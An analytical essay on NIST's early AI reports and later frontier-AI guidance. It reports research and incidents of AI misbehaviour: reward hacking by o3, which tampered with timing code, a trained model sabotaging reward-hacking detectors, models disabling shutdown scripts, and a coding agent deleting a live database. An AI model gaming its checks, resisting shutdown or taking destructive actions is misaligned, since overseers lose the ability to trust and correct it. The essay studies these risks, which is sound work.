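The guidance for frontier AI omits SP 1270's warning about human oversight, and the omission matters most in monitoring. NIST suggests scanning for misuse automatically and then having people check what the software flags. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are malicious, and the software catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The reviewers receive about 1,009 conversations, of which fewer than 1% are malicious. As the earlier arithmetic on human review suggested, reviewers' attention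 drifts when so few of the flagged conversations are malicious. NIST recommends testing the detection system with red teams, which might expose careless reviewers if the tests cover human review as well as the software.

SP 1270 recommended that companies check for bias throughout a system's life. The newer guidance also recommends continuous testing, but for dangerous abilities. It advises companies to test during training, after training, and again when someone builds the model into a product, then monitor for misuse after release. This advice may have come from SP 1270 through the AI RMF, which calls for regular testing and which the newer guidance refers developers to. But continuous testing is so widespread that the guidance might have included it anyway. CAISI has since published a separate report on monitoring deployed systems, NIST AI 800-4.

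### The European code and a laboratory's policy

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, covers many of the same topics and has more legal force. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

The code's central term, "systemic risk", comes from that Act. Developers must assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. They must also define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. Neither loss of control nor these tiers came from NIST's early reports.

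Other parts of the code resemble NIST's work but are not clearly taken from it. The code calls for a safety margin and for evaluators who draw out a model's full abilities, as NIST AI 800-1 had six months earlier. It is more explicit than NIST about validity, calling for tests that are sound in themselves and informative about the real world. It also lists discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate, which NIST AI 800-1 had left to other documents, among the features of a model that can contribute to systemic risk.

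Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a different origin. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, ten months before the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. The policy sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and requires stronger protections once a model reaches one. Its levels of protection are modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The May 2025 version, since revised, included a set of thresholds for models that could automate AI research, a possibility that none of NIST's early reports discussed.

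That version did name NIST, though not its work on AI. Its advice on protecting a model's parameters from theft listed SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and NIST's guide to secure software development. NIST AI 800-1 recommends the same two documents. NIST had been an authority on computer security for decades before 2019, and companies seem to have borrowed most readily from its work in that field.

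### Where the institute's methods came from

The institute, NIST's office for frontier models, shares an approach to risk with the agency's early programme, though it did not necessarily grow out of that work. Maia Hamin of the institute co-wrote the 2025 attack taxonomy with Apostol Vassilev, who also co-wrote the report on bias. The government could put the institute inside NIST partly because the agency had spent four years learning to discuss AI with companies that it could not regulate.

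The methods in the guidance for frontier AI came from outside NIST's early reports, which contain nothing on how to run an uplift study. Capability thresholds came from laboratories, and AgentDojo came from academic researchers. Some of the attacks that made AgentDojo's results alarming came from the UK institute's red team. For transparency reports, NIST AI 800-1 suggests following commitments that companies had already made to governments, including those at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

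DualChem is an example of how the work is now divided. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed expertise in building tests. Scale would like to build more such tests, so its account is partly promotional, but the division it describes is plausible. NIST's part resembles what it has always done, bringing rivals together to agree on how to measure.

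The second view is therefore more accurate about methods, and the first about institutions and security vocabulary. Dependence on outsiders makes independent evaluation harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models without being selected by DeepSeek. But CAISI could download those models without permission, whereas it needs the developer's agreement to test an American model before its release.

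## Which safety concerns the reports left out

Every version of NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics from 2019 to 2023 includes safety. Security, explainability and bias each got a major report in those years, but safety did not. The gap is in the programme as a whole, and it would be unfair to fault the individual reports for omitting dangers outside their subjects. Still, the wording of the three reports gives a good idea of which dangers their authors had in mind.

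### What the texts contain

| Term | Draft NISTIR 8269 (2019) | NISTIR 8312 (2021) | SP 1270 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Absent | Absent | In a warning about decision-support software |
| Alignment | Absent | Absent | With legal standards |
| Reward | In the definition of a type of machine learning | In the name of a chart | In research on fairness |
| Autonomy | Absent | Absent | Absent |
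| Catastrophe | Absent | Absent | Once, about bias used as a weapon |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | As a public fear |

SP 1270 lists "AI safety" among its keywords but does not use the phrase in its body. Schwartz and colleagues mention catastrophic harm in a single sentence, about people deliberately causing it by exploiting the biases in models "as a weapon at scale". They cite a military manual on information operations, an article on social bots, a guide to reporting on online extremists, and a study of how disinformation could cause a blackout.

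The reports came closest to broader safety concerns in a passage on values. It describes whether machine learning systems can operate "in line with our societal values" as still a matter of "considerable research and concern". This is nearly a statement of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. But the next sentence is about racism and other discrimination, and the reports do not return to the general question. A later passage quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's hope that human-centred design will make "out-of-control technologies" less likely, without discussing what those might be. The glossary does cover one problem of control, in which automation hands a task back to a person who has lost track of the situation, but the danger there is an unprepared human rather than a system that keeps control.

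Tabassi and colleagues restricted the 2019 taxonomy to adversaries with "malevolent intentions". They left out design flaws and biased data because the research they were summarising did not count these as security problems. The adversary could be an insider, since the taxonomy includes tampering with the learning algorithm, which an employee could do.

The focus on attackers in NIST's draft on adversarial machine learning matters most in its discussion of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The draft warns that an attack could make such an agent act "unintelligently". Its glossary also describes an "enchanting attack", in which an attacker predicts the agent's future states and plans how to lure it into a chosen one. The draft thus covers an agent that an attacker steers to a bad outcome, but not one that reaches the same outcome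 because its developer designed the reward badly.

NISTIR 8312 similarly considers only deception that a developer or an adversary builds. It describes a way to fool LIME, software that explains a model's decisions by sending the model altered copies of an input. Those copies look slightly unlike real data, so a dishonest lender can add a detector that recognises them and passes them to a harmless model, while a biased model decides on real applicants. Testers of frontier models now also have to consider whether a model behaves differently in tests without anyone having designed it to. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was in a test.

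### Concerns that were already in print

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its main example is a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for seeing no mess, can earn the reward by covering the mess or disabling its own camera. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system meets its objective as written but doesn't do what its developers meant. In December 2016, OpenAI described a real case in which software that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points drove in circles hitting the same targets. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

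Frontier models also engage in reward hacking. METR (2025), in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, found it in about 30% of OpenAI's o3 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thinks the rates probably differ because o3 could see all the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster. Instead, it returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, so it is unlikely that o3 cheated because it misunderstood the request.

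"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses unsafe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error may do something disastrous before it learns not to, such as pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. Clear examples are harder to find among language models, because developers do most of the trial-and-error training in simulated environments. The nearest cases involve finished products. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes.

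A different problem arises when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analysed this problem four months before NIST released its draft taxonomy. Training selects a model for its behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training examples. The worst case the paper considered was a model that behaves well during training to avoid being modified, then stops behaving well once it is in use. The paper included no experiments, but Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported a simple one in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles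 well, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal.

The evidence from large models is more worrying but also more artificial. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the figure is not an estimate for released models, but the result does show that reward hacking and broader misbehavior can be connected.

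Dangerous capabilities are abilities that would let a user do serious harm even if the model works as designed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed such uses. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because of worries about misuse, and released it six days after NIST's draft taxonomy came out. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, March 2022) gave a stronger warning. It reported that software that normally avoided toxic molecules, when changed to seek them out, proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. NIST published SP 1270 eight days later, so the result came too late to be used in that report.

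The reports left out the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks, a concern that now has some of the best evidence from real use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It said the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

*Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) explained how people could lose control of a machine that has no malice. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off first, which has a 30% chance of happening. The agent can expect 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, so it has a reason to disable it even when the task is harmless.

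Schlatter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. Some models rewrote or disabled the script, in one case in up to 97% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an early version of the test and blamed ambiguous instructions, because the models they tried complied once the prompt gave shutdown priority. The later paper reports that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. Disabling a script falls far short of escaping human control, but it is the behaviour predicted in the 2015 argument.

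Some of this literature appears in the NIST reports' own bibliographies. Tabassi and colleagues cite a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a 2018 collection that also reprints Steve Omohundro's essay on why AI systems with goals might resist being switched off. Schwartz and colleagues take their definition of AI from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that introduces the alignment problem in its first chapter. They also cite a Stanford survey of foundation models that has a section on safety and alignment, and the paper that introduced GPT-3, which discusses misuse just before bias.

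### How far proxies, shortcuts and off-label use go

One could argue that SP 1270 covered part of the alignment problem under other names. The argument is strongest for proxies. The hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness had an objective that differed from what its users wanted, as does a robot rewarded for not seeing a mess. Schwartz and colleagues also trace the fault to the objective, noting that a model's "accuracy" depends on an objective function that someone chose.

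The difference is in what the system can do about the proxy. The hospital program only made predictions, so it could not run up patients' bills to make itself look right. A robot can act on the thing it is measured by. Suppose it has 10 minutes, and can either clean one mess a minute or hide three a minute under a rug. If it spends $t$ minutes cleaning, its reward is

$$R = t + 3(10 - t) = 30 - 2t,$$

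which is highest at $t = 0$. The robot gets 30 points for cleaning nothing, whereas honest work would have earned it 10. A less capable robot that had never discovered the rug would have done the job.

This changes which remedies work. SP 1270 tells developers to show that a measure captures what they intend. For a predictor, they can do that by checking past records, as the health researchers did. For an agent, past records may show no problem because no earlier system had found a way to score well on the measure without doing what the developers intended. The report does describe feedback loops, in which a program's decisions alter the data it is next trained on, but these are side effects that the program doesn't choose its actions to produce.

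SP 1270's warning about shortcut learning partly covers the concern that a model will learn the wrong goal. A hiring program that responds to bookshelves and a game-playing agent that runs to the right instead of toward the coin have the same fault, because their training data never separated the cue from what mattered. Moving the bookshelf or the coin exposes it. A developer who took the warning seriously would therefore catch some wrongly learned goals, but this test would not catch a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

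"Off-label" use covers the least. The idea depends on a statement of what a product is for, and a general-purpose chatbot has no narrow purpose to depart from. Schwartz and colleagues were also thinking of organisations that apply a tool carelessly, and advice to be cautious does not stop a user who intends harm. They do say that people can misuse or abuse decision-support software, but their point is that such software can do as much harm as a system that makes the decisions itself.

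SP 1270, NIST's report on AI bias, partly covers badly specified objectives and wrongly learned goals, but mostly leaves out the other safety concerns. It has no equivalent of unsafe exploration and doesn't discuss agents that have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Attempts to raise the subject

In one of the published comments on the draft of SP 1270, John Raffensperger asked NIST to consider "the paperclip-making AI that took over the world". This is a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine with the harmless goal of making paperclips uses up everything else to make them. In Raffensperger's reading, the machine had "a fine objective function" but too few constraints, and above all no constraint to follow the law.

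He used the story to argue for regulation, saying that developers should build legal limits into software and that a regulator should test for them. This approach is sensible for a lending program, where the law is fairly clear about what is forbidden, but less convincing for the machine in the story. Legislators wrote the law for people and left out much that people would never do or could not do. A system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy its constraints may find those omissions, just as the robot found the rug. The final report does not mention the example.

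Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) for NIST while it was drafting the AI Risk Management Framework. They wanted organisations to identify possible misuses as well as intended uses, and to include in every assessment the factors that could turn a failure into a catastrophe, such as badly specified goals or the same fault appearing in many critical systems at once. They also asked NIST to write a supplement for general-purpose AI.

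NIST adopted some of this, or arrived at it independently. Version 1.0 of the framework recommends that when "catastrophic risks are present", organisations safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. This is stronger than anything in the three earlier reports and is the closest NIST's early work comes to a rule for when not to deploy a system, but each organisation decides for itself whether catastrophic risks are present. The framework also recommends having ways to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and an appendix warns that the failures of large pre-trained models are hard to predict. It gives no method for estimating catastrophic risk and does not discuss reward hacking or learned goals. A team including Barrett published its own supplement to the framework before NIST released the Generative AI Profile.

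### Whether NIST could have been expected to do more

NIST's mandate partly explains the omission, since nobody was pressing the agency to cover these concerns. Phillips and colleagues describe NIST as "a metrology institute" whose priorities come from statute, the White House, and the needs that industry, other agencies and researchers express. Trump's 2019 order asked for standards against malicious attack, and companies wanted help with explanations that regulators would accept. But the mandate also allowed NIST to write about accidents. Safety was one of the seven properties in its own 2019 plan, and in 2021 Congress included it among the terms NIST had to define.

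The systems then in use are a better excuse for these omissions, at least in the 2019 draft. Most AI products classified images or scored applications, and a classifier that sees one photograph at a time has no way to hide a mess or disable an off switch. The excuse is weaker for SP 1270, which called large language models "the dominant trend in deep learning today" and predicted that they would grow in importance. SP 1270 also described decision systems that put the AI in the "driver's seat", with little human involvement, but the harm it discussed from these systems was unfair treatment.

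NIST covered other subjects before there were good ways to measure them, so the difficulty of measuring these dangers probably doesn't explain why it left them out. Phillips and colleagues included a principle on knowledge limits, and Schwartz and colleagues wrote a whole report on socio-technical factors. Simple shared tests, which are close to what NIST does best, also existed for some of the missing concerns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, presented a set of small simulated environments for testing whether an agent games its reward, explores safely or allows people to interrupt it.

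Who took part may also explain the omissions. The reviewers of the 2019 draft came from MITRE, Virginia Tech and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Commenters on the bias draft included a sociologist, a privacy consultancy, security companies and the American Statistical Association. A process that relies on volunteers tends to reflect its participants' concerns, and researchers on AI accidents were a small group with little experience of federal standards. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The group was not obscure, since the 2016 paper came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and NIST could have invited them.

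The most serious defence of these omissions is that NIST was right to put present harms first. When it wrote the reports, hospitals were already using programs that underestimated how ill Black patients were, while the best-known case of reward hacking involved a boat in a video game. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and many of his colleagues agreed. A small agency that spent its time on such scenarios would have had less time for people who were losing jobs and medical care, and it might have let companies talk about a future problem instead of their existing products.

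Given the evidence from 2019 to 2022, NIST was right to spend most of its effort on bias, explanation and attacks, but that doesn't justify leaving the other concerns unnamed. The 2019 glossary includes the "one pixel attack", and a definition of reward hacking would have taken little space. NIST had warned in its own plan against standards that come too late, and ChatGPT appeared eight months after SP 1270.

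The focus on present harms also led to advice that does not suit irreversible ones. Schwartz and colleagues recommend "a clear acceptance that incidents can and will occur", with an emphasis on detecting and correcting them quickly. That works when a lender can reconsider an application or a hospital can enrol a patient it had missed. It is the wrong approach to the release of a toxin, for example, because the first incident may be the one the organisation had to prevent.
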